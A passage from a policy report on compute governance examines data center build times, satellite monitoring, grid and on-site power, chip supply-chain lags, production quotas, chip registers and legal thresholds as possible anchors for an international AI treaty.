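Limiting new sites would leave other gaps. Amazon plans to nearly double the IT power at New Carlisle by March 2028 without leaving the campus, and xAI turned warehouses it bought into data centers. Buildings are not the scarce input either, as Meta's idle tents show. A site's size is also only loosely related to its computing capacity. Colossus 2 had less IT power in June 2026 than New Carlisle had in October, but over a third more computing capacity. The owner may also divide a site among many users and never train a single large model on it.

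The data center building is a weak anchor for AI rules because it takes too little time to build, and a developer in a hurry can use an existing factory or a tent instead.

### What an observer can see during construction

Building a large data center quickly doesn't make it less conspicuous. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, taken every few days, are sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs. Commercial images show the cooling units, rows of backup generators and substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse.

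An analyst can then estimate the data center's power from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and measures their fans, because more and larger fans remove more heat. A Google building in Omaha had seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans. This implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, and a permit document gave almost exactly the same figure. Most estimates are rougher, but Epoch AI expects four out of five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true IT power.

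Observers can tell which buildings are in use. In August 2026, a drone with an infrared camera filmed six of Meta's tents in Ohio and showed heat at the roof vents of four but not the other two. The gas plant beside them was running at 69 percent of its capacity, which is consistent with four of the six tents being in use.

A small research group did all this without any right to enter a site. A treaty body with inspectors could surely do better, and it would need to, because Epoch AI estimates that its database covers only 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. The true share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 percent. Many of Amazon's buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, and Epoch AI once mistook the cooling units on a building in Wisconsin for a different type and got an impossible power estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. Some local governments don't publish permits, and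 small sites are even harder to find. Satellite images also can't show who is using the chips, and the contracts are often secret.

How much warning monitoring gives depends on how the developer starts. An observer who spotted the land clearing at Abilene and New Carlisle would have had 16 months before the first buildings came into use. At Colossus 2, the observer would have had less than eight months, and the first cluster came online only about six weeks after images showed 121 chillers in place. Colossus was set up in an old factory, so it needed no new shell, and it took four months in all. To get earlier notice of such conversions, a treaty would have to require owners to report them before installing cooling or power equipment. Inspectors could compare those reports with the deliveries that packaging firms declare.

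## Grid connections, turbines and on-site power

Some of Meta's tents in Ohio may stand idle until mid-2028 for lack of electricity. Developers use the term "time to power" for how long a site must wait for the electricity it needs to run. A data center takes one to two years to build, while a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places, according to the International Energy Agency's 2026 report *Key questions on energy and AI*. Power therefore looks like the slowest step, though developers have several ways to avoid the wait for a grid connection.

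### How a large site gets its connection

Grid operators call a customer of this size a large load. The developer applies to the local utility, stating where the site is, how much power it needs and how quickly its consumption will rise. Engineers at the utility and the regional grid operator then run a study, simulating the network with the new load to find lines or transformers that would overload, including when another line or plant fails.

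If the study finds a problem, the utility has to upgrade the network first. This may mean replacing one transformer or building a new high-voltage line across several counties, and these upgrades account for most of the difference between short and long waits. The utility or the developer also builds a substation at the site, where transformers lower the voltage. The last step is energization, when the utility tests the protective equipment and switches on the supply, often in stages as the halls fill up.

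Power plants go through a similar process to connect to the grid, but in a separate queue. People often cite the length of that queue as if it were the wait for data centers. The two waits affect each other because the same engineers study both kinds of request, and a region short of power can't serve a new load until someone builds a plant.

ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, publishes figures for both:

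| ERCOT queue | Size | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Large loads | over 230 GW in January 2026 | from 63 GW in December 2024 |
| Wind and solar plants | 225 GW | slower |
| Gas plants | 57 GW | doubled since April 2025 |

Data centers made up about three quarters of the large loads in December 2024. The large loads in ERCOT's queue would nearly quadruple the highest demand it has ever served, which is 85 gigawatts. Most of them will never be built. A developer can apply in several places and build in only one, and the IEA warns that only a "limited and uncertain share" of such projects may go ahead. A regulator who treated the queue as a list of future data centers would greatly overestimate how many will be built.

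The waits of five to ten years for a grid connection apply to places where the network is full. Three of the largest AI sites have probably passed one gigawatt within 16 to 29 months of land clearing, which would have been impossible if each had applied for a connection on the first day and waited five years. Developers of such sites look for places with spare capacity, such as Abilene, which already had a substation, or bring their own generators. The best locations will fill up, however, so later projects may wait longer.

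### Transformers, turbines, lines and reactors

| Item | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Large transformer | 2–3 years |
| Gas turbine | about 5 years |
| New transmission line | 4–8 years in advanced economies |
| Nuclear reactor | just over 10 years (the two newest at Vogtle, Georgia) |

The IEA's figures for transformers and turbines cover the time from order to delivery and exclude installation. The Vogtle figure runs from the first concrete to commercial operation and excludes years of licensing. Technology companies are nevertheless interested in small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to build mostly in factories. Modern Power Systems reports that conditional agreements to buy power from them grew from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 gigawatts in 2026. The buyers owe nothing if the reactors aren't built. New reactors will hardly affect AI computing before the 2030s.

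Turbine deliveries are slow because manufacturers have other customers to serve first, not because a turbine takes five years to make. American buyers ordered roughly 54 gigawatts in 2025, and buyers elsewhere accounted for nearly 60 percent of the market, so world orders were about 130 gigawatts. The leading manufacturers can make 50 to 60 gigawatts a year, so their backlog grew by more than a year's output in 2025.

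Some of these orders may be precautionary. The IEA describes a "scarcity mentality" in which companies rush to reserve turbines before the wait gets longer, much as chipmakers are asking ASML about machines for 2030. A treaty that relied on the five-year wait for turbines would depend on an order backlog that could shrink quickly if demand cools or the factories expand.

### Generating power on site

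On-site power is generated at the data center and can be used before a full grid connection is ready. Most of it comes from burning natural gas in turbines derived from jet engines or in large piston engines, because both start quickly and come in small units. Some developers use fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, mainly where noise and air pollution rules are strict.

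Generators fail more often than the grid. A gas turbine is typically available for 85 to 95 percent of the year, whereas data centers aim for at least 99.999 percent. If a site that needs one gigawatt has ten 100-megawatt turbines, each available 95 percent of the time, all ten are available together only 60 percent of the time. With 15 turbines, the site falls short of one gigawatt for about 28 minutes a year, which is close to the reliability of a good grid. If each turbine is available only 85 percent of the time, the site needs 20 to do as well.

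This simple calculation agrees with the IEA's finding that a one-gigawatt site needs at least 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines, but it assumes that turbines fail independently. If they share one gas pipeline, an interruption stops them all, so the operator may also need stored fuel or diesel generators.

Turbines also change output too slowly to follow the power demand of AI work. Thousands of chips switch between tasks at the same moment, and in one recorded case the power draw of a block of a data center rose from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second. A turbine derived from a jet engine takes about five minutes to reach full output from a standstill and can then change its output by about half its capacity per minute. A 50-megawatt unit would need roughly a minute to match that rise, so batteries have to supply the missing power in the meantime.

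All this makes on-site power expensive. With turbines that are available 85 percent of the time, it costs about $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour, while large industrial customers in the cheapest American states pay as little as $60 for grid power. For a one-gigawatt site running at 70 percent of capacity, the difference comes to $740–980 million a year. That is about 2 percent of the $40–50 billion it costs to build and equip the site. Most of that money goes on chips, which lose value while they sit idle. Starting several years sooner is worth the extra expense, so high costs alone will not keep AI companies in the queue for a grid connection.

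The supply of equipment might. The IEA followed 63 on-site plants in satellite images, with a planned capacity of 50 gigawatts:

| Stage | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before construction | nearly 90% | 75% |
| Site preparation | 1% | 10% |
| Buildings visible | 6% | 11% |
| Complete or nearly so | 5% | about 5% |

The share of completed plants hardly changed in a year, which is a poor result for a method that is supposed to be fast. More plants should open soon, since a fifth of the capacity is now under way. The IEA projects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas plants worldwide in 2030, which would supply 9 to 20 gigawatts of data centers after allowing for spare turbines. In the United States, on-site projects would cover 6 to 13 percent of the growth in data center capacity.

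### Other ways to avoid the wait

A developer can offer to use less power when the grid is short of it. Grids must be able to meet the year's highest demand, so they have spare capacity most of the time. Under a non-firm connection, the operator may cut off or reduce the customer's supply during peaks, so it can connect the site before finishing every upgrade. The data center then runs on batteries or generators, or postpones work such as training. In *What data center developers need to know about FERC’s large load directives* (Savalia, 2026), an electrical engineer argues that customers who are ready to reduce their grid use in this way will get power faster.

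Operators of large data centers also request more grid capacity than they use. In one study by the Electric Power Research Institute, hyperscale sites used 75 percent of their connection capacity on average, and smaller sites that rent space to several customers used 57 percent. Some of the unused capacity is a reserve for peaks and future growth, but other customers could have had the rest.

Developers can also build beside an existing power plant, or on the site of a retired one or an old factory, where the lines and substation are already in place. OpenAI's site at Lordstown has this advantage. Such sites are limited, and the utility may have promised their capacity to someone else.

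How much time each method saves depends on the site. The estimates below are for a data center that takes two years to build and would otherwise wait five years for a grid connection, so no method can save more than three years.

| Method | Possible saving | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Turbines already reserved or in stock | up to 3 years | few are available |
| Turbines ordered now | none | about 5 years to delivery |
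| Engines or fuel cells | up to 3 years, if delivered within 2 | supply, gas pipeline |
| Non-firm connection | from months to nearly 3 years | needs backup or work that can wait |
| Existing plant or factory site | up to 3 years | few sites |
| Batteries alone | little | they store power but don't generate it |

The first two rows show why the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* doubts that on-site generation is faster "at scale". A company that reserved turbines early can start years ahead of its rivals, but the industry as a whole can install only as many turbines as the factories deliver.

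### One site with and without the grid

xAI's first cluster in Memphis is the largest data center so far to have used on-site generation as its main source of power. It had more than 400 megawatts of gas turbines in 2024 and 2025. xAI later removed some of them, when a 150-megawatt grid connection came into service with 150 megawatts of batteries as backup.

The cluster's first 100,000 H100s were online by early September 2024 and needed about 140 megawatts, almost exactly what the grid connection that arrived in spring 2025 could supply. By using turbines instead of waiting for that connection, xAI started the cluster roughly eight months earlier, a large saving compared with the 122-day construction period. But the connection itself took only about a year, far less than the waits people usually warn about.

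A new one-gigawatt site in a crowded region would face a different timetable. Suppose the developer decides to build in January 2027, orders everything at once and finishes the buildings in two years:

| | Grid connection | Turbines ordered now | Turbines already reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings finished | January 2029 | January 2029 | January 2029 |
| Transformers delivered | 2029 to early 2030 | 2029 to early 2030 | 2029 to early 2030 |
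| Power available | 2032–2037 | 2032 or later | 2029 to early 2030 |
| Generating capacity to buy | backup only | 1.3–1.7 GW or more | 1.3–1.7 GW or more |

Ordering new turbines saves no time where a grid connection takes five years, but would save several years where it takes ten. A developer who has already reserved turbines can start operating up to three years before the quickest grid connection. Someone who saw only the application for a grid connection could therefore expect the site to open in 2032 when it would open in 2029. Even with reserved turbines, the site needs transformers, which may arrive a year after the buildings are finished.

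### The United States, Europe, the Gulf and China

On-site gas plants for data centers are almost all in the United States, largely because gas there is cheap. The IEA assumes a US gas price of about $4 per million British thermal units, whereas the main European price averaged $12 in 2025. On-site power as reliable as the local grid would cost $190 to $300 per megawatt-hour in Europe, while industrial customers in the EU pay about $150 on average for grid power. European developers therefore have less reason to build their own plants instead of waiting for a grid connection.

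The European Commission wants to triple the EU's data center capacity in five to seven years. If the slower estimates of waiting times are right, a site that applies for a grid connection today would open after that deadline. Projects already in planning would more than double capacity if all went ahead, so the target depends heavily on sites that already have a connection or are well along in the queue.

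Planned data centers in the Middle East total almost 10 gigawatts. The gigawatt-scale projects among them have about ten times the capacity of all the region's existing data centers. Gas is plentiful. Governments own much of the electricity sector, so one authority can often approve the site, the power plant and the power line together. But these countries buy turbines from the same manufacturers as everyone else. The 2026 war in the region is another risk, and the IEA says it could influence where companies build their data centers.

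China lacks chips more than it lacks power. Huawei hoped to make 600,000 of its top AI chips in 2026. At two kilowatts each, they would draw 1.2 gigawatts, about as much as one of the largest American sites. China connected more than 350 gigawatts of new wind and solar capacity in 2024 alone. These plants produce well below their capacity for most of the year, but the difference is so large that power could hardly be what limits Chinese AI. Senior Chinese officials have warned against building too many data centers, and developers have recently canceled many projects.

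The fuels differ as well. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports these projections from the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November:

| Region | Main source of data center electricity in 2030 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | natural gas | about 60% |
| European Union | renewables | about 70% |
| China | coal (AI data centers) | nearly half |

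An equal limit on power for AI would therefore affect the two countries very differently. It would worsen a shortage that American companies already face, while Chinese companies without enough chips might never reach the limit. A limit on chips would do the reverse. Negotiators may have to combine the two limits, or accept that each side will prefer to limit whatever the other lacks.

### New connection rules in 2026

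American rules on large loads changed several times in 2026. On June 18, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates power transmission between states, issued orders to six of the country's largest grid operators. PYMNTS's *FERC Orders Grid Operators to Fast-Track Data Center Connections* (2026) describes them as orders to speed up connections, but formally they were show-cause orders, which require an operator to defend its current rules or propose better ones. ERCOT was not among the six, because its grid lies largely outside FERC's authority.

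*Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that FERC did not go as far as the Trump administration wanted but kept the grid operators on a "short leash". Commissioner David LaCerte said that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, according to *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

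PJM runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states, including the dense cluster of data centers in Northern Virginia. It wanted to be able to curtail large loads that did not bring matching new generation with them, but FERC rejected most of that plan in October. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, reports that FERC did so because the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory.

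A month later PJM proposed to study requests from large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review. The two procedures have run separately, so the change would let a developer who brings a power plant have the load and the plant examined together. Other operators concentrated on flexible loads, rules for customers who supply their own capacity, and making costs transparent (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC has also approved a non-firm service for large loads in the Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the Great Plains, and more states are adopting special tariffs for large loads (Utility Dive, *Data Centers and the US Grid*).

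A one-year study would shorten only part of the wait, because any new line the network needs would still take years. Non-firm service could have a larger effect, because it lets a site start before the line is finished. Governments are trying hard to cut the delay that a treaty would use as its anchor. Many countries are also removing speculative projects from their queues by demanding larger deposits and firmer deadlines, which should make the queues shorter and more informative.

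### Power as an anchor

Power lines, reactors and full grid connections take a long time to build, but a determined company can get electricity much sooner. Eight months of rented or reserved turbines were enough for xAI. Because a rule has to work against the fastest builder, power supply is a much weaker anchor than those long build times suggest.

Total supply is growing quickly too. The IEA reports that electricity use by AI data centers rose 50 percent in 2025 and expects it to triple between 2025 and 2030, growing about 25 percent a year. Chips also perform 30 to 40 percent more computation per watt each year. At these two rates combined, the world's AI computing would grow by 60 to 75 percent a year, even with power as scarce as the IEA assumes. The November outlook projects that all data centers together will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, twice the present level.

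It is less clear how long power will remain the bottleneck. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) calls power grids, rather than chips, the real bottleneck, and reports that the IEA counts 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. Meta's idle tents support that view. But the IEA also cites analysts who estimate that memory makers can supply enough high-bandwidth memory for at most 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027, roughly what the agency expects companies to install. The power and memory limits are close together, and which one is the bottleneck probably differs from site to site. The IEA expects the physical constraints to ease after 2030, about when a treaty negotiated now might take full effect.

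Power supply is the weakest place to enforce a rule, because thousands of utilities sell electricity and developers can generate their own. Large gas turbines come closest to a chokepoint, since GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of them. But only about a tenth of American turbine orders in 2025, or around 4 percent of orders worldwide, were meant to power data centers directly. Restricting turbines would mostly hurt countries that need them for homes and industry, and data centers could switch to engines, fuel cells or solar panels with batteries.

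Governments can still ration power within their own borders. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and has since invited applications for only 200 megawatts. But developers can build elsewhere. Southeast Asia has more than 6 gigawatts of proposed projects, and neighboring Malaysia accounts for much of the growth. A national limit therefore needs similar limits in nearby countries. Even one country may struggle to settle who has the authority to cut off a data center, as FERC's dispute with PJM shows.

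A duty to report seems more practical than a quota. Each government could require utilities to report applications for grid connections above a certain size, and developers to report any large generators they order or install for a data center. Reports from developers are essential because the fastest projects may not wait for the grid. Utilities already have most of the information, including how much power each site uses once it is running. They would often know about a project before anyone cleared the land, but an inspector would have to confirm that an application had led to a signed contract and an equipment order before treating it as a future data center.

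## The delay between a rule and its effect on AI computing

ASML will probably remain the only seller of EUV machines into the early 2030s, so a treaty can refer to them without soon going out of date. But a machine that ASML ships this month won't add to the world's running AI chips before 2028, and a ban on shipping it would take just as long to reduce their number. Rules that apply further upstream tend to stay current for longer, but they also take longer to affect data centers.

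### The stock of chips and the yearly additions

Companies already own tens of millions of AI chips, which will keep working whatever happens to production. Next year's computing capacity therefore depends mostly on what exists now:

capacity next year = capacity now + chips added − chips retired

A rule about fabs, lithography machines or packaging changes only the second term on the right.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 totaled about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times the total a year earlier, so buyers added about 13 million in 2025. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You of Epoch AI, finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, buyers would add about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, bringing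 the total to about 53 million.

Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which would give 52 million. The close match is weak confirmation, because both figures come from Epoch AI's sales estimates. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of those estimates could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

Growth in global AI computing capacity seems to have slowed. An earlier estimate put it at 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown in sales, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the gap before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had brought in no revenue by July. But Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled in a single quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents (You, *Broadcom TPU shipments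 doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*). The calculations below assume that sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

Retirements hardly matter for now because few AI chips are old enough to retire. Epoch AI thinks a chip typically lasts three to six years. If sales multiply by 2.5 every year, the latest year accounts for 60 percent of all chips ever sold, and the latest two years for 84 percent. Even if chips lasted just three years, only the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents sold in 2024 would go out of service in 2027.

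A chip that has been sold may not be running yet. Epoch AI's reference scenario assumes a lag of one quarter between sale and operation, which puts about 42 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2026. With a lag of two quarters, the figure would be 33 million. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install its hardware in early 2025 and a few weeks by the end of that year. But chip designers often record a sale when they deliver to a server assembler, well before the final customer receives the chips.

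### From wafer to running server

| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Installing and qualifying an EUV machine | 6–12 months | assumption |
| Processing a wafer in the fab | 3 months | assumption |
| Packaging, final assembly and testing | 2 months | Epoch AI's estimate of eight weeks |
| Server assembly, delivery and installation | 3 months | Epoch AI's reference scenario |

Chips from a wafer that a fab starts today would therefore be running in a server in about eight months, and chips from the first wafers made with a newly delivered EUV machine in 14 to 20 months. The 14-to-20-month range is a guess, though TSMC expects less than a year between the first tools and production at its second Arizona fab.

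### Three halts beginning today

Suppose governments halt one step of the chain worldwide at the end of 2026 and everyone complies. Without the halt, running capacity would reach about 108 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

| What stops | When running capacity first falls below the trend | Running capacity at that point |
|---|---|---|
| EUV deliveries | March to September 2028, at the earliest | 125–200 million |
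| Fab output of AI chips | end of May 2027 | 62 million |
| Data center energization | at once | 42 million |

Energization is the last step, so halting it has the quickest effect. It is also the easiest halt to get around, because operators could replace old chips with new ones in halls that already have power. If computing per megawatt keeps rising by 40 percent a year, total capacity could eventually grow that fast without new sites. The fabs would also keep running, and unless buyers canceled their orders, more than 80 million H100-equivalents would pile up in warehouses during 2027. Their owners could install them within months of the halt ending.

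A rule's effect would depend heavily on whether governments exempted sites under construction. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts at just 40 campuses in an advanced stage of construction, most of which already have cooling and electrical equipment in place. If each H100-equivalent needs 0.6 kilowatts (the figure for Colossus 2, improved by 40 percent), those campuses could house 40 million of them. Exempting these campuses would let running capacity nearly double.

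The same article shows how uncertain the trend itself is. It defends a forecast of 43 gigawatts of new data centers in 2027 against the investor Brad Gerstner, who expected about 25. Staying on the trend would take roughly 40 gigawatts. If Gerstner is right, running capacity will reach only a little over 80 million by the end of 2027, even without a rule.

If governments stopped wafers from leaving the fabs, running capacity would still grow by almost half, because about 11 million H100-equivalents are already sold but not yet running and another 9 million are in packaging and testing. If governments let the fabs finish the wafers they had started, capacity would keep growing for three more months, to about 79 million H100-equivalents.

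After that, capacity would fall only as chips wore out. It would return to today's level by the end of 2028 if chips last three years, or by the end of 2031 if they last six. Six years seems more realistic under a halt, because owners who couldn't buy replacements would keep their old chips running.

If EUV deliveries halted, existing machines would keep running, and AI chips use only some of the advanced wafers. The four leading American designers used 12 percent of those wafers in 2025. If their needs grew 2.5-fold a year, they would need all of them by late 2027, or by early 2029 if better designs got 40 percent more computing out of a wafer each year. Until then AI companies could outbid phone makers for wafers, so the halt might not slow production of AI processors at all before 2029. Memory could bring the effect forward, though not to before 2028, because HBM is already in short supply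 and SK Hynix is waiting for EUV machines of its own.

These delays also apply when a halt ends. If ASML resumed deliveries after three years, it would take another year or two for the fabs to install the machines and for the chips they make to be running in servers. Because an upstream rule is also slow to undo, it could reassure a country that worries about its rivals withdrawing from the agreement.

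### Proposals to limit production

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes production quotas as part of a "Compute Pause Button", a system for preventing very large training runs. Governments would define high-performance AI chips by their computing density, memory bandwidth or benchmark results. They would then divide a quota among the producing countries and require chipmakers to hold a license for output above a set amount. The quotas are modeled on OPEC's oil quotas and the annual limits that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled substances. Chipmakers would log each batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger, and inspectors would check the ledger against factory output and shipping data. A company that cheated could lose its license or its access to lithography machines.

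The same proposal includes a register of chipmaking equipment, from EUV machines and their mirrors to the bonding machines for advanced packaging. The register would help inspectors find secret production. The quota examples list the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, but not China. Chinese fabs make Huawei's chips, so a quota that excluded China would mainly shift market share to Huawei.

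A production quota limits additions to the stock of AI chips, so the stock can keep growing under it. If governments froze output at its 2026 level of 33 million H100-equivalents a year, the total sold would still rise from 53 million to about 120 million by the end of 2028. On the present trend, it would reach about 340 million.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further with a draft treaty that would ban large training runs. The institute argues that superintelligent AI built with today's methods would probably kill everyone. Under the treaty's sixth article, inspectors would track AI chips from the fabrication of processors and memory until someone installs them in a declared facility. Any plant where such tracking wasn't possible would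 have to stop making AI chips until it was.

A council, at first only the United States and China, could also cap annual production. The cap should leave room for "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion" but prevent a country from building up a reserve and then leaving the treaty. This limit would be much tighter than it sounds because most chips in use are so new. Replacement would require at most 5 million H100-equivalents in 2027, about 85 percent less than the industry sold in 2026. Suppliers that have just spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants would dispute how much expansion counts as "modest".

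The draft treaty controls chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips, because a chip is useful for a few years while a machine can produce chips for many. Members could normally sell one another AI chips, but each sale of equipment would need the council's unanimous approval. Equipment controls have little effect in the first two years and a large effect afterward, so they suit a treaty that its members expect to last.

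### Is the existing stock already enough?

One objection to all these production limits is that the chips for a dangerous training run already exist. The largest training run in an Epoch AI summary, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Newer models may have used more, but companies rarely publish the figure. If its roughly 1.5 million H100-equivalents ran at 30 percent of their peak speed, Colossus 2 alone could repeat the Grok 4 run in 13 days. It would pass the limit of 10^24 operations in Scher and colleagues' draft in under 40 minutes.

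Leading developers could also keep adding computing power for a while after the world's stock of AI chips stopped growing. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20 percent of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year. If both companies have kept up that pace, they now use roughly a quarter to a third. If the fabs halted production, the two companies could keep growing at that rate for another 14 to 16 months by outbidding everyone else who rents chips. Recommendation systems and smaller AI companies would run short of chips first.

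A production halt alone does have the limits the objection describes. Scher and colleagues accept this and propose registering and monitoring existing chips too. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, every member would have to declare the location, type and quantity of chips in its clusters above a low size limit, then update the list every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, so that nobody could write off working chips and keep them.

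Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a register of their chips would be quick to compile and cover most of the total. It would still miss enough hardware for several frontier developers. If the five companies' share has not changed, the remaining 29 percent comes to about 15 million H100-equivalents, ten times the capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also leaves smuggled chips out of its estimates for China.

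Some people would rather register only new chips and let growth make the old ones irrelevant. At the present pace, chips sold before 2027 would be only 16 percent of the total two years later. Scher and colleagues answer that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which growth doesn't reduce. A production cap would also stop new chips from diluting the old ones, so a treaty that capped output and registered only new chips would leave most of the world's computing unregistered for years.

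A register also doesn't show what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would at first need continuous access to the sites, because chips that can reliably report their own use are probably two to five years away. They hope to retrofit chips already being tracked in one or two more years, faster than the four years Ansari cites for spreading new hardware.

They also considered shutting down the industry and destroying the chips. A country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild, whereas it might need very little time if it could take over its own data centers. They rejected this option because they think monitoring can work and existing AI services are valuable. That judgment depends on fast enforcement, since the slow supply chain offers no protection against someone who already has the chips.

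### Buying and building before the rule applies

Running capacity is growing by about 8 percent a month. If that trend continued and six months passed between signing a treaty and applying it, capacity would grow by 60 percent, even if nobody rushed to add more before the rules applied. The industry would deliver another 19 million H100-equivalents in the 120 days that the draft allows for the first register.

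Shortages of EUV machines, packaging and memory limit how much a rush of orders could add to this, because world production of AI chips can't jump to meet sudden demand. Buyers in one country can still stockpile at the expense of others, as Chinese companies did with HBM in late 2024. This would change who holds the chips when the treaty begins, which may worry negotiators more than the total number of chips.

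A sudden rule leaves buyers less time to stockpile. In April 2025 the United States banned Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. According to Epoch AI, the H20 made up about 13 percent of Nvidia's computing revenue that spring, which is almost exactly China's share of the company's revenue in 2024. With a few months' warning, Chinese buyers would surely have bought many of the H20s that Nvidia was left with.

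Countries that negotiate a treaty know its rules are coming, so developers have time to act first, and they can rush buildings more easily than chips. A developer who hears that a halt on connecting new data centers to power is coming can connect half-finished halls early and install the chips later. Negotiators could remove most of the incentive to rush by choosing a reference date in the past, such as the day talks were announced, and counting everything a company buys or switches on after that date against its later allowance. They would need reliable records for that date, so countries would have to set up a register of chips and sites before agreeing on limits.

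## Cluster capacity and power draw as legal thresholds

A register of chips and sites needs a minimum size for entries, or governments would have to list every gaming computer. A law can set that minimum in operations per training run, operations per second, chips or megawatts. These units convert only roughly into one another, and different people can check each of them.

### What each unit measures

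| Limit on | What it measures | Who can check it | How early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation (FLOP) | the work done to train one model | the developer, or the cloud company that rents out the chips | from plans beforehand, from logs during the run |
| Computing capacity (FLOP/s) | the fastest the hardware can work | an inspector with a list of chips and their datasheets | before any training |
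| Number of chips | hardware of a given type | an inspector on site, or packaging firms from their delivery records | before any training |
| Power (MW) | the electricity supply of a site | utilities, permit offices, satellite analysts | often before the site opens |

Training computation is the closest of the four to what worries regulators, but outsiders can't measure it. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio suggest in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (2024) that software built into the chips could report whether a training run has passed a threshold without revealing the training data. They expect companies to resist even that, as Apple did in 2016 when the FBI wanted access to a locked iPhone. Governments would also have to decide who does the checking and how to keep the information secure.

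People often confuse operations per second with total operations. Bernabei and colleagues, for example, describe the thresholds in the EU's AI Act (10^25) and the 2023 US executive order on AI (10^26) as operations per second, but both count the total operations in a training run. A cluster that performed 10^26 operations per second would need 100 billion H100s.

A legal threshold based on the number of chips also needs to specify their speed, which depends on numerical precision. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. American export rules therefore multiply the speed by the number of bits, which gives 989 × 16 = 15,824 at either precision. Scher and colleagues use this product to define an H100-equivalent in their draft treaty. They also count either the actual number of training operations or the 16-bit equivalent,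 whichever is higher, so a developer can't halve the official total by switching to 8-bit numbers.

### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first major attempt to turn a cluster into a legal unit. It applied to machines that met three conditions:

- They stood together in a single data center.
- Networking of over 100 gigabits per second connected them.
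- Their theoretical maximum capacity for AI training was 10^20 operations per second.

Anyone who acquired such a cluster had to tell the government where it was and how much computing power it had. The order did not limit the cluster's size or use. No cluster was known to be that large until xAI switched on 100,000 H100s in Memphis eleven months after the order.

The order did not specify a precision, which greatly affects how many chips are needed to reach the threshold. At 16 bits, it takes about 100,000 H100s to reach 10^20 operations per second, but at 8 bits it takes only 50,000. Nvidia also advertises double the 8-bit speed for calculations that skip zeros in the data, a feature called sparsity, and at that speed 25,000 would have been enough. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that excluded sparsity, raised the networking condition to 300 gigabits per second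 and no longer required the machines to be in one place. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The order is no longer in force, but two bills in Congress use its numbers. One uses 10^20 operations to define a "covered data center". The other, S. 2938, defines an advanced AI system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to CongressDocket, a website that summarizes bills. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty allows much faster changes. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both accepted it.

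### Bills that count megawatts

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and the effects of data centers on their neighbors. A facility counts as an AI data center if it is used to develop or operate AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill leaves undefined. It also counts if it has a rated capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts and either uses liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack.

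The test for racks and cooling is a sensible way to tell AI hardware from ordinary servers, because racks of AI chips usually draw far more power. But an air-cooled server with eight H100s draws only about 10 kilowatts, so a developer could install one per rack and stay below the threshold. Doing so would waste floor space, and officials could still argue that the facility was running AI at scale.

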